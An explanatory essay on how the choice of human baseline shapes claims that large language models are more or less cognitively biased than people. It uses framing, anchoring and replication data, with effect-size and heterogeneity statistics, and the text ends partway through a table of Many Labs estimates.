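# Which humans? Choosing the baseline for claims that AI is more or less biased than people

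## What a claim of "more biased than people" asserts

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment or choice caused by something that should not matter, such as the wording of a question. Psychologists have studied these shifts in people for about half a century. More recently, researchers have given the same kinds of tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of them report that the models are more biased than people, less biased, or biased by some multiple of the human amount. Each such report needs a human baseline, which is the human result compared with the model's.

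### One problem in two wordings

The best-known test of this kind is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined a disease outbreak that threatened to kill 600 people and chose between two programs to fight it. A group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read the same outcomes described in deaths: 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the sure option, compared with 22% in the second.

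The bias is the gap between those two figures. Neither percentage alone shows bias, since a cautious person may well prefer the certain 200 and a bolder one may prefer to gamble. Each student read only one version, so no individual student showed the bias.

The procedure needs almost no change for a model. The experimenter sends the gain version in many fresh conversations and the loss version in many others, then counts the answers. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested an outbreak much like the original and three other topics (a reserve fund, a storm, a wildfire), each in both wordings, with a total of 120 conversations per wording. GPT-4.1 took the safe option every time under the gain wording and 38% of the time under the loss wording. All six models took the safe option more often under the gain wording.

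### Measuring the gap

When the responses are choices, the simplest measure is the difference between the two percentages. It is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points for the 1981 students and 100 − 38 = 62 for GPT-4.1.

Many bias tests ask for a rating or an estimate instead of a choice, and a shift of one point means something different on a 5-point scale and on a 100-point scale. Researchers then often use Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the two averages by the spread of the answers:

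$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD_{pooled}}, \qquad SD_{pooled} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)SD_1^2 + (n_2-1)SD_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

Here M is a group's average, SD is its standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical answer lies from the average) and n is its size. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, uses an example with averages of 7.7 and 8.7 and standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.82. If the groups are the same size, the pooled standard deviation is 0.887. Ignoring the sign, d is 1 / 0.887, or 1.13, so the groups differ by a little more than one standard deviation. Lakens points out that the customary labels (0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large) are arbitrary and recommends judging a d against other effects in the same literature.

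The effect size d can mislead when one of the groups is a model, because it divides the difference between the averages by the spread of the answers. Halving the spread doubles d even if the averages stay the same. A model that gives nearly the same answer on every run can therefore have a very large d for a shift that would look modest in points.

Either measure comes with sampling error. Had Tversky and Kahneman handed their questionnaires to a different 307 students at the same universities, the gap might have been 46 points, or 55, for no better reason than who was in the room. The fewer the respondents, the larger this wobble. For a gap between two percentages, the usual formula for its typical size, the standard error, gives

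$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{152} + \frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{155}} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval, here roughly 40 to 60 points. The 95% describes the method: if researchers repeated the study many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

That is the true gap for students like these, with this questionnaire. The interval does not cover other people or other wordings, and the disease problem shows how much those can matter. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, reran it on computers with 6,271 people from 36 samples, with small changes to the text. Converted to d, the 1981 result is 1.13, with a confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.37. The rerun gave 0.60, about half the original result and well outside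 the original's interval. No single study's interval includes heterogeneity, the variation in the true effect from one sample to the next. The same limit applies to studies of models. Chandramouli and Gernand note that their intervals mainly reflect repeated runs on the same prompts, so a thousand more runs would narrow them without showing how the model behaves on a new scenario.

### Four claims in one phrase

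*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes bias in AI as "not merely a mirror, but an amplifier of human bias". A statement like that could mean that models shift in the same direction as people, shift further, shift some number of times as far, or end up further from the right answer. Human evidence that would support one of these claims may be useless for another.

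A claim that models are biased in the **same direction** as people can be supported without new human participants, provided that earlier research has settled the direction of the human bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and used a program that picks answers at random, rather than a human sample, as its reference point. Most of the biases went in the same direction as in people. Two were strongly reversed on average: status quo bias, where people tend to stick with what they have, and the disposition effect, where investors sell winners and hold on to losers. In both cases the models leaned towards change.

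The direction of the gain and loss framing effect is well established in people. The effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in 86% of Klein and colleagues' samples and significantly reversed in none. A claim that a model shifts in the same direction as people therefore doesn't depend on whether the human d is 1.13 or 0.60. Chandramouli and Gernand report only that their models and their 198 student participants shifted the same way, and decline to compare the sizes. The human evidence for other biases is less solid. The decoy effect, in which people choose an option more often when a worse version of it is added, has a record of failed replications.

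A small change to the prompt can also reverse the direction of a model's bias. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that one sentence giving gpt-oss-120B a disagreeable persona reversed the model's framing effect. The paper argues from results like this against giving a model a single bias score, and the same objection applies to any claim about "the model" that doesn't specify the prompt.

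A claim that AI is more biased than people, or less, requires a measurement of how large the human bias is, preferably on the same task. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, come close to the ideal design. They took passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models judged which passage of a pair better fitted the named style. Some saw true labels ("human" or "AI"), and others saw the labels swapped. People chose the GPT-4 passage 47.8% of the time under its true label and 61.5% of the time under the human label, a shift of 13.7 points. The models chose it 29.8% and 64.1% of the time, a shift of 34.3 points. To support a claim of "more biased", a study must test whether the effect of the labels differs between people and models, not only whether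 each shift differs from zero. Haverals and Martin ran that test and found a clear difference.

In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same 22 dilemmas to models and a representative US sample of 285 people. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models had a larger omission bias, the preference for doing nothing over acting, than the people did.

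Whether AI is more biased than people can depend on the model, even within one study. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) offered choices between gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The conversational models, which answer without reasoning at length first, were considerably more sensitive to gain and loss framing than the people were. The reasoning models were not, so "AI is more biased than people" would be true only of the conversational models in this comparison.

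Haverals and Martin call the models' shift "2.5-fold stronger" than people's, which is 34.3 divided by 13.7. A multiple depends more on the accuracy of the human number than a claim of "more" does, because the human number is the divisor, and a small error in a small divisor can change the result a lot. Their standardized measure for percentages, Cohen's h, is 0.70 for the models and 0.28 for people, again a ratio of 2.5. The 95% interval for the human value runs from 0.19 to 0.37. Even with the models' value held at exactly 0.70, the multiple could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.7, so "more" is well supported but the size of the multiple is uncertain.

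If people do not show a bias at all, a model's bias cannot be expressed as a multiple of theirs. The models in the moral dilemmas also tended to answer differently depending on whether the question put an option as a "yes" or a "no", and PsyPost reports that people had no such tendency. If people show the bias only very slightly, the multiple can be huge even when the model's bias is small.

How many times larger one bias is than another also depends on the measure. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compares two groups of models on how differently they rate the emotionality of women and men. The gap in models centred on English is 5.4 times the gap in models centred on Chinese, Japanese and Korean by one version of d, and 4.1 times on the raw five-point scale. Measures can disagree much more near the ends of a percentage scale. In some conditions, Chandramouli and Gernand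 let the models read cards with extra information about the options. With four cards, Gemini 2.5 Flash's framing gap across all wordings fell from 30 percentage points to 8, so the original gap was almost four times the later one. On the log-odds scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the effect stayed at −2.1.

The choice of baseline also limits how large the ratio between model and human bias can be. A gap cannot exceed 100 points, so a model can be at most twice as biased as people against the 1981 baseline of 50 points, and at most five times as biased against a baseline of 20 points.

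A claim that AI is more biased than people can mean that its answers are further from the correct ones. Testing this requires a standard of correctness, which human data alone cannot provide. Ge and colleagues used as their standard a hypothetical agent that always picks the gamble with the higher expected payoff. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1, while those of the 360 human participants correlated at 0.14. Yet the people and the reasoning models were similarly sensitive to framing. Two groups can therefore shift by similar amounts when the framing changes, even if one group's choices are much further from the standard.

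Two cautions apply to that 0.14. Ge and colleagues think it probably reflects their selection of gambles, which emphasized cases where people don't maximize expected payoff. Maximizing expected payoff is also one norm among several. A person who prefers a sure $70 to a 75% chance of $100 gives up $5 on average, and many people would not call that a mistake.

### When a larger shift is not a larger error

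In the disease problem, neither program is the correct choice, because both save 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman appeal to a norm of consistency, which requires that a preference between two options not reverse when only the description changes. A larger gap between the choices made under the two wordings is therefore a larger inconsistency. That is a real fault in an adviser, but it does not mean that more of the individual choices are wrong. A model that gambled every time under both wordings would have a gap of zero.

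When a question has a correct answer, a larger shift can produce a smaller error. Suppose a lake is 500 metres deep, and people and a model both guess 300 on average. If they are first shown the number 600, people guess 350 on average and the model guesses 450. The model has shifted three times as far but ended up closer to the truth. If the 600 came from a roulette wheel, the model was lucky. If it came from an old survey of the lake, the model used evidence that people largely neglected, and calling it "three times as biased" would wrongly count its better use of evidence as bias.

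Under this definition, whether a shift counts as a bias depends on what "should not matter". Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) illustrate this with a medical example in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. A 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate are arithmetically the same, but a physician may choose the hopeful or the grim description in light of the alternatives. A patient who responds to the description is then responding to something the physician knows. They conclude that calling a shift an error requires a normative choice, which measuring the shift does not provide.

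Even in the disease problem, choosing differently under the two wordings may not show bias. Chandramouli and Gernand observe that their two outbreak wordings may not be exact complements, since one mentions only the people saved and the other states that 400 will die. A reader who takes "200 people are saved" to mean "at least 200" has a reason to prefer that option.

The shift is harder to defend in the case of authorship labels. If human writers generally did better at these exercises, the label would be a sensible clue to quality. But without labels, people picked the GPT-4 passage 55.3% of the time and the models picked it 49.4% of the time, so the blind judgments gave little reason to treat the human label as a sign of quality. That makes the shift look more like a mistake, though there is no correct answer for style, and the result still cannot show that the models judged style worse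 than the people did.

### Which human number?

GPT-4o, another of the six models in the framing study, had a gap of 41 points. It is less biased than people if the baseline is the 1981 students, who had a gap of 50 points, but more biased if the baseline is Klein and colleagues' rerun, which corresponds to a gap of just under 30 points. The students in Chandramouli and Gernand's own study had a gap of 19 points (confidence interval 8 to 30) when they chose after reading little or no extra information. That baseline would make GPT-4o about twice as biased as people.

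None of the three human figures is perfectly comparable to GPT-4o's, which averages over four topics. The two older ones come from the disease problem alone. The 198 students saw each topic in only one wording, with the gain scenarios always first, so their 19 points reflect topic and order as well as wording. Still, GPT-4o's number is the same in all three comparisons, and the verdict changes from "less" to "more" biased depending on which people it is compared with. The claim therefore depends on which human number belongs in the comparison and how certain that number is.

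## Where published comparisons get their human numbers

The most reliable way to get a human baseline is to recruit people and give them the same questions as the model. Many researchers instead take the human result from an earlier publication, which is cheaper, but the date, wording and participants of the earlier study seldom match the model's test. Others use no human baseline and score the model against a correct answer or an unbiased control.

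### A physician baseline from 1982

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both long since replaced, on ten biases in medical decisions. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a short clinical case and told the models to answer as clinicians. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that Wang and Redelmeier created 500 synthetic clinicians, each with its own mix of specialty, experience, gender and location, and gave each one both versions of every case.

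In the lung cancer case, GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of its answers when given survival rates and in 12% when given death rates. It always listed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, as a possible diagnosis when the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but did so 26% of the time when the case opened with the patient's chronic lung disease. It rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate in 85% of answers if the patient later died, and in none if the patient recovered. Wang and Redelmeier suggest that such biases "can be larger than observed in practicing clinicians".

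The clinicians in that sentence took no part in the study. For the surgery case, Petrova puts the human gap at 34 points and attributes it to earlier studies of physicians, which she does not name. The figure very probably comes from McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. *Puzzle*, a teaching item on Statistics.com, describes an experiment of this kind in which 84% of physicians who read about survival chose surgery, compared with 50% of those who read about mortality, a difference of 34 points.

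McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Tversky and Kahneman reprint the problem in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. In the mortality version, 10 of every 100 surgery patients die during the operation or soon after it, 32 die by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of five years. With radiation the figures are 0, 23 and 78. The survival version gives the same facts as the number of patients still alive, which is 90, 68 and 34 after surgery and 100, 77 and 22 after radiation. Surgery offers a better chance of surviving five years but carries a one-in-ten risk of dying almost at once.

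The physicians and GPT-4 did different tasks. The physicians chose between two treatments for themselves, as patients, while GPT-4 played a clinician and wrote open-ended recommendations for someone else. The physicians also made their choices in or before 1982, with the surgery and radiotherapy of that time in mind. Any of these differences could move the human number up or down, and nobody can know by how much without giving physicians GPT-4's version of the case.

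Sampling error is a smaller worry. McNeil and colleagues divided their respondents among several conditions, including some in which the treatments were not named. If about a quarter of the physicians, 106 people, read each of the two relevant versions, the 95% confidence interval around their 34-point shift runs from roughly 22 to 46, well below GPT-4's shift of 63 points. The P values that Wang and Redelmeier print beside GPT-4's percentages test only GPT-4's own shift, not the difference between GPT-4 and the physicians.

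The wording of the problem matters far more. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, gave the 1982 problem to 150 students in Milan, a third of them in medicine and a third in statistics. The students' gap was 61 points, almost the same as GPT-4's. Many who read the mortality version thought the arithmetic was wrong. Some had added 10, 32 and 66 and got 108 deaths among 100 patients, but the figures are cumulative, so the 32 already includes the 10. This mistake is unlikely with the survival version, since anyone alive after five years was also alive after one.

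Macchi and Zulato then reworded the deaths from surgery as 10, then 22 more, then 34 more, and made matching changes to the rest of the text. They tested the old and new wordings on another 180 students. The gap was 42 points with the old wording and almost disappeared with the new one. In a further experiment, 430 people read only about deaths. Of those who read the cumulative figures, 52% said the numbers were wrong, compared with 11% of those who read the "more" wording.

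| Who answered the lung cancer problem | Surgery, survival version | Surgery, mortality version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, as given in *Puzzle* | 84% | 50% | 34 |
| Respondents in 1982 overall, as given by Macchi and Zulato | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| 150 students, old wording | 81% | 20% | 61 |
| 90 students, old wording | 64% | 22% | 42 |
| 90 students, clearer wording | 73% | 71% | 2 |
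| GPT-4 as synthetic clinicians | 75% | 12% | 63 |

The human figures are fairly close together for the survival version, so most of the disagreement about the size of the human bias comes from the mortality version, where the share choosing surgery ranges from 20% to 71%. In the 1982 study, the overall gap between the two versions is half the physicians' gap, probably because it includes conditions that the physician figure leaves out, such as those with unnamed treatments. Medical training seems to matter less than wording. Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect of wording was no smaller in experienced physicians than in clinic patients, and Macchi and Zulato found it in both their medical students and their other participants.

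The fairest human row for GPT-4 depends on how its case presented the deaths. If the case listed them cumulatively, the old wording is the right match, and GPT-4 may have shifted no further than the Milan students. If the case gave a single death rate, the misreading could not arise, and the clearer wording better shows what people would do. But the row for the clearer wording can't be used to calculate how many times larger GPT-4's shift was, because a gap of 2 points among 90 students is indistinguishable from zero. Macchi and Zulato also acknowledge that misreading is only one possible explanation of their results. Two earlier studies listed deaths separately for each period, and only one still found a framing effect.

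Even a perfect physician baseline would support a claim only about GPT-4, because other models can respond differently. Petrova reports that Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect in the surgery case and shifted in the opposite direction from people in some other cases.

GPT-4 also did better than clinicians on one of the ten biases, base-rate neglect, which is the tendency to ignore how common a disease is when interpreting a positive test. GPT-4 correctly allowed for false positives in 94% of answers to one version of the problem and 93% of answers to the other. Petrova notes that clinicians did badly on such problems in earlier research. The choice of human baseline hardly matters here, since no group of clinicians could be much less biased than GPT-4 was.

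### The answer most people gave

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, also take their human results from the literature, but they use only the most common answer, not the share of people who gave it. They put 16 questions from psychology to 12 models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, the newest from 2024, 100 times each. They counted a response as rational if it fitted the laws of probability and expected utility theory, which weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. They counted it as human-like if it was irrational and matched the most common human answer in earlier research. All other responses went into a third category.

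One question comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In the first version, you receive $1,000 and then choose between $500 more for certain and a coin flip for $1,000 more or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip to lose $1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people took the certain gain in the first and gambled in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same pair of answers in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B took the certain option both times in every run, which Bini and colleagues classify as rational.

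Across the 16 questions, the models' answers depended on whether a question concerned preferences or beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and rational answers to all ten belief questions, such as how to judge a probability. Bini and colleagues also found that the four large newer models were 27 percentage points more likely than the four older ones to give a human-like answer to a preference question, and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer to a belief question. In this study, whether newer models were more like people therefore depended on the type of question.

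The human answers behind these labels come from publications dated between 1961 and 2009. Many go back to a particular experiment, such as Ellsberg's 1961 choice between an urn with a known mix of coloured balls and one with an unknown mix. Others come from examples in literature surveys. Bini and colleagues took the loss aversion question, about whether to accept an even bet to win $110 or lose $100, from Barberis and Thaler's 2003 survey of behavioral finance. The impatience question, a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow followed by the same choice a month later, comes from a 2002 review of research on time preference. To find out how many people answered such a question, and who they were, a reader would have to go further back than the source Bini and colleagues cite.

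Bini and colleagues also changed one question. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 version, a shopper can save $5 on a calculator by driving 20 minutes to another branch. People were more willing to make the trip when the calculator cost $15 than when it cost $125, although the saving was the same. Bini and colleagues shortened the drive to 5 minutes to allow for inflation since 1981. The adjustment is sensible, but it leaves the human answer to the new version unverified. Many people might drive 5 minutes to save $5 whatever the calculator costs, in which case the "human-like" answer would no longer be the common one. A small new sample of people could have tested this.

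Questions with two parts raise a further difficulty. Bini and colleagues classify the pair of answers that a model gives in one run, and they build the human-like pair from the majority answer to each part. But fewer than half of people may give both answers. If 60% of people choose the certain gain and 60% choose the risky loss, as few as 20% may do both.

Reducing people to their most common answer also hides how strong a bias is. Suppose 60% of people give the biased answer to a question and a model gives it every time. The model counts as human-like, although it shows the bias far more reliably than people do. The study's statistical test checks whether more than half of a model's responses fall into the category, so its result would be the same whether 55% or 95% of people had answered that way. Such a label can support the claim that a model errs in the same direction as people, provided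 the human majority still holds, but not the claim that it is more or less biased than they are, unless the model makes almost no errors.

Bini and colleagues had a closer match in two tasks from recent experiments in economics, which they ran on the six models that could read charts. In the forecasting task, which comes from Afrouzi and colleagues (2023), participants see 40 values of a random series and predict later ones. Each value follows the rule

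$$x_t = \mu + \rho x_{t-1} + \epsilon_t,$$

where μ is a constant, ε is a random shock and ρ is the persistence, the share of the previous value that carries over. At ρ = 0 the latest value is no help in predicting the next one. At ρ = 1, with μ set to zero as it was here, the latest value is the best available guess. People forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, especially when it is low.

Bini and colleagues kept the original values for the constant and the size of the shocks, then calculated the persistence (ρ) implied by each model's forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated persistence, as people do. The larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were close to the true value when predicting the next value, but overestimated persistence when predicting five steps ahead, where people's forecasts are also more biased.

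Afrouzi and colleagues told participants in one condition what kind of process generated the series. This information made no difference to people's forecasts, but it made the larger models' forecasts more biased. Without a closely matched human result, a reader might have assumed that people make the same error.

The investment task follows Bose and colleagues (2022), who showed each of 1,000 share price charts to four people and asked how much they would invest. Each model saw 1,000 such charts four times. The visually striking parts of the chart, which also sway people, affected the larger models' investments more than the smaller models'. In both tasks, Bini and colleagues compare the patterns of bias but not their sizes. Their confidence intervals for ρ apply to the models' estimates, and they do not calculate how much further a model's answers were from the truth than people's.

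### People recruited for the comparison

Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave people and models the same moral dilemmas, so both sets of answers come from the same wording and the same decade. Their representative US sample supports a general claim better than a class of students would, but the "human biases" in the paper's title are still those of people in one country on one set of dilemmas.

The title says that language models "amplify" those biases. That word fits the omission bias but not the yes-or-no bias, which the models showed and the people did not. A baseline borrowed from older research on omission bias might have missed this difference, because researchers have to ask people both versions of the question to learn that the wording doesn't affect their answers.

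In their study of authorship labels, Haverals and Martin could also test the difference between the two shifts directly because they had individual answers from both people and models. Wang and Redelmeier had only published percentages from physicians, so they could not have done this in the same way, although they could have put an interval around the human gap.

The human number can still vary from one new sample to the next, though. Macchi and Zulato recruited both of their student groups at the same university and gave both the 1982 wording. The gap was 61 points in the first group (95% interval about 49 to 74) and 42 in the second (about 24 to 61). GPT-4's 63 falls inside the first interval and just above the second. A researcher who had recruited only the second group might well have reported that GPT-4 was more biased than people, but would have found no sign of this with only the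 first.

### No people at all

Some studies don't need a human number because they test only whether a model is biased. Malberg and colleagues' comparison with random answers is one example. The "rational" category in Bini and colleagues' study is another. It is based on calculation, so it would still be valid if every human experiment they list were wrong.

One of their questions, for example, comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 work. A large hospital has about 45 births a day and a small one about 15. Which has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies are boys? If boys and girls are equally likely, the chance of such a day is about 15% at the small hospital and 7% at the large one, or roughly 55 days a year against 25. The small hospital is therefore correct, regardless of how people answer. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it every time, and Llama 3 70B chose it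 in 88% of runs.

Such a score can show that a model makes a systematic error, that one model makes it more often than another, or that a new prompt reduces it. It cannot show that a model is more biased than people, but it can sometimes show that a model is no more biased than they are. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rational answer to all ten belief questions in every run, so no group of people could do better on the same questions. Finding out whether people would do worse, and by how much, still requires testing people.

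Wang and Redelmeier compared the models with strict rules of rationality and with earlier results from clinicians. The evidence that GPT-4 was inconsistent is much stronger than the evidence that it was more inconsistent than physicians, because showing inconsistency requires only GPT-4's own figures of 75% and 12%.

The table sets out the main comparisons by the source of their human baseline.

| Study | Source of human baseline | People | Same items for people and models? | Human uncertainty in the comparison |
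|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Redelmeier, surgery case | Earlier research | Physicians, probably from the 424 tested by McNeil and colleagues | Similar problem, but a different role and form of answer | Not covered by the P values, which test GPT-4's own shift |
| Bini and colleagues, psychology questions | Most common answer in publications from 1961 to 2009 | Various earlier samples | Mostly, with at least one changed question | None; people count only as a majority |
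| Bini and colleagues, forecasting and investment | Experiments published in 2022 and 2023 | Participants in those experiments | Closely matched tasks | None; the comparison is of patterns |
| Cheung, Maier and Lieder | New sample | 285 people, representative of the US | Yes | Can be estimated from the 285 people's answers |
| Haverals and Martin | New sample | 556 people | Yes | Included in a test of the difference between the two shifts |
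| Malberg and colleagues | None; random answers as control | None | Does not apply | Does not apply; no claim about size relative to people can follow |

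## How much the same experiment varies from one sample to another

Chance could explain why Macchi and Zulato's two groups of Milan students differed by 19 points on the same lung cancer problem. The difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so two groups with the same true gap would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. The groups may also have differed in some real way, perhaps in how comfortable they were with statistics. Two samples are too few to tell these explanations apart, but several dozen can be enough if everyone takes the same test.

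### One protocol, many samples

In a multi-site replication, a coordinating team writes one protocol, many laboratories run it on their own participants, and the coordinating team analyses all the results together. Klein and colleagues' 2014 rerun of the disease problem was part of such a project, Many Labs 1, which tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Twenty-five of the samples were American and the rest came from nine other countries. Each participating team agreed to test at least 80 people and to post a video simulating its procedure. All participants answered through the same website, but 27 samples were tested in a laboratory and nine online. Teams outside the US translated the text where necessary and converted feet and miles to metric units.

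Klein and colleagues count ten of the 13 effects as replicated. Two failed completely. In the original studies, photographs containing an American flag had made people more conservative (d = 0.50), and a faint picture of banknotes had made them more supportive of the social system (d = 0.80). In Many Labs 1 the two effects were 0.03 and −0.02.

The judgment biases that researchers now test in language models replicated much better. One is the sunk cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because of money already spent. Participants imagined holding a ticket to a football game on a freezing day, and were more inclined to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free (d = 0.27, close to the original 0.23). Another is anchoring, in which a number shown beforehand pulls an estimate towards it. Participants saw a figure that was far too high or far too low before estimating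 a quantity. The effect ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 across four questions, compared with 0.93 in the original study. This comparison is loose because the original figure is an average over 15 questions from a different design.

No sample was much more prone to these effects overall than any other. Klein and colleagues found that the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results associated with a grouping, was 0.75 when they grouped results by effect and 0.005 when they grouped them by sample.

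*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested 28 effects in 125 samples, with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Each sample completed about half of the tests. Fifteen effects (54%) were statistically significant in the original direction, and 21 were smaller than originally reported. The median effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

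One of the effects that replicated was the shopping problem that Bini and colleagues adapted for models. In 1981, 68% of people would make a 20-minute trip to save $5 on a cheap item, and 29% would make it to save $5 on an expensive one. With updated goods and prices, the figures were 49% and 32%, so the gap fell from 39 points to 17. The bias remains, but Bini and colleagues' "human-like" label assumes that most people would travel for the cheap item, and in this much larger sample slightly more than half would not.

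Many Labs 2 also tested a subtler kind of anchoring. People estimated what share of a new phone's sales would come from their own region, and the phone was called either P97 or P17. The name shifted estimates by 6 percentage points in the original study (d = 0.30) but by less than 1 point in Many Labs 2 (d = 0.04). The Mount Everest question therefore cannot provide the human baseline for a study that puts a number in a product name, although researchers call both effects anchoring.

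### Separating real variation from chance

Results vary from site to site even when the true effect is the same everywhere. In five of the 36 Many Labs 1 samples, the framing effect in the disease problem was not statistically significant, so those teams, working alone, might have reported that framing had no effect. But if the true gap were 29 points at every site and each site tested 100 people, about five sites would miss significance by chance, so chance alone can explain those five results.

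The random-effects model separates this kind of scatter from real differences. It gives each sample its own true effect, the result that the sample's population would produce with unlimited participants, and treats these true effects as draws from a bell curve:

$$d_i = \theta_i + e_i, \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad e_i \sim N(0, \sigma_i^2)$$

Here d_i is the effect observed in sample i, θ_i is its true effect and e_i is its sampling error. The true effects have mean μ and standard deviation τ (tau), which is the heterogeneity. The size of the sampling error, σ_i, depends mainly on the number of participants. Analysts estimate tau from the variation left after accounting for sampling error.

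To test whether any real variation exists, they calculate Cochran's Q:

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{(d_i - \bar{d})^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The Q statistic adds up the squared distance of each sample's effect from the weighted average, in units of that sample's sampling error. If all K samples share one true effect, Q should be around K − 1, or 35 for the 36 samples of Many Labs 1. The disease problem gave 37.0, about what chance would produce. Another test asked people how far they agreed with a quotation about rebellion, which half of them thought was by George Washington and half by Osama bin Laden. Its Q was 67.7, and Klein and colleagues trace part of the excess to a stronger effect in American samples.

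Many papers report I² instead, the percentage of the observed variation that comes from real differences. Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, define it as

$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where σ² is the typical sampling variance. By convention, 25% counts as small, 50% as medium and 75% as large. But I² is a ratio, and its size depends on how many people each site tested. Suppose tau is 0.20. With 100 people per sample, the sampling variance of d is about 0.04, the same as tau squared, so I² is 50%. With 300 people per sample it rises to 75%, and with 33 it falls to 25%. The true effects are equally far apart in all three cases.

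In Many Labs 1, the anchoring question about Chicago's population and a question about whether to "allow" or "forbid" speeches against democracy both have an I² of about 75%, but their taus are 0.36 and 0.50. To know how much the human effect varies between samples, readers need tau, which is in the same units as the effect.

The units of tau need checking, too. Many Labs 2 describes tau values near 0.10 as slight heterogeneity, but it converted most of its effects to correlations, and a change of 0.10 in a correlation is a change of at least 0.20 in d. In the less-is-better effect, for example, people who judge one gift on its own tend to find an expensive scarf more generous than a cheap coat, even though the coat cost more. The average correlation for this effect was 0.39, with a tau of 0.099. In terms of d, the true effect in 95% of comparable samples would lie between about 0.4 and 1.4,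 so the variation is not slight if the effect is used as a divisor.

### The range for a new sample

The range just given is a prediction interval. The confidence interval around a pooled effect covers uncertainty about the average sample, so it shrinks as researchers add more sites. The prediction interval shows where the true effect in one new, comparable sample is likely to fall, and it can never become narrower than the real variation between samples. A common approximation is

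$$\mu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE_\mu^2},$$

where SE_μ is the standard error of the estimated mean. A stricter version replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger number, because tau is itself an estimate.

In an invented example, a bias has a mean d of 0.40 across human samples and a tau of 0.20. Ignoring the error of the mean, the 95% prediction interval is 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.20, or 0.01 to 0.79. If the human data came from 36 samples of 100 people each, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would be about 0.31 to 0.49. A model with a d of 0.70 would be clearly above that interval, and so more biased than the average human sample. But it would be inside the prediction interval, and about 7% of comparable human samples would have a larger true effect.

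The result from one new sample of 100 people is even more uncertain, because sampling error adds to the real variation. The observed d could easily be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.95. If a single small group served as the human baseline, this model could look less biased than people or many times more biased, depending on which people were recruited.

These ranges, including the prediction interval of 0.01 to 0.79, describe effects in whole samples, not in individuals. The people within any one sample differ from one another far more than the samples do.

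### Anchoring, framing and sunk costs

Olsson-Collentine and colleagues reanalysed both Many Labs projects with the random-effects model. The table gives their estimates for the Many Labs 1 tests that resemble common tests of language models, and prediction intervals calculated from them, ignoring the error of the mean. The last column uses the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for tau, because estimates of tau from 36 samples are somewhat imprecise.

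| Test | Mean d | Tau | I² | Prediction interval | Prediction interval with tau at its upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, height of Mount Everest | 2.41 | 0.69 | 91% | 1.05 to 3.77 | 0.54 to 4.28 |
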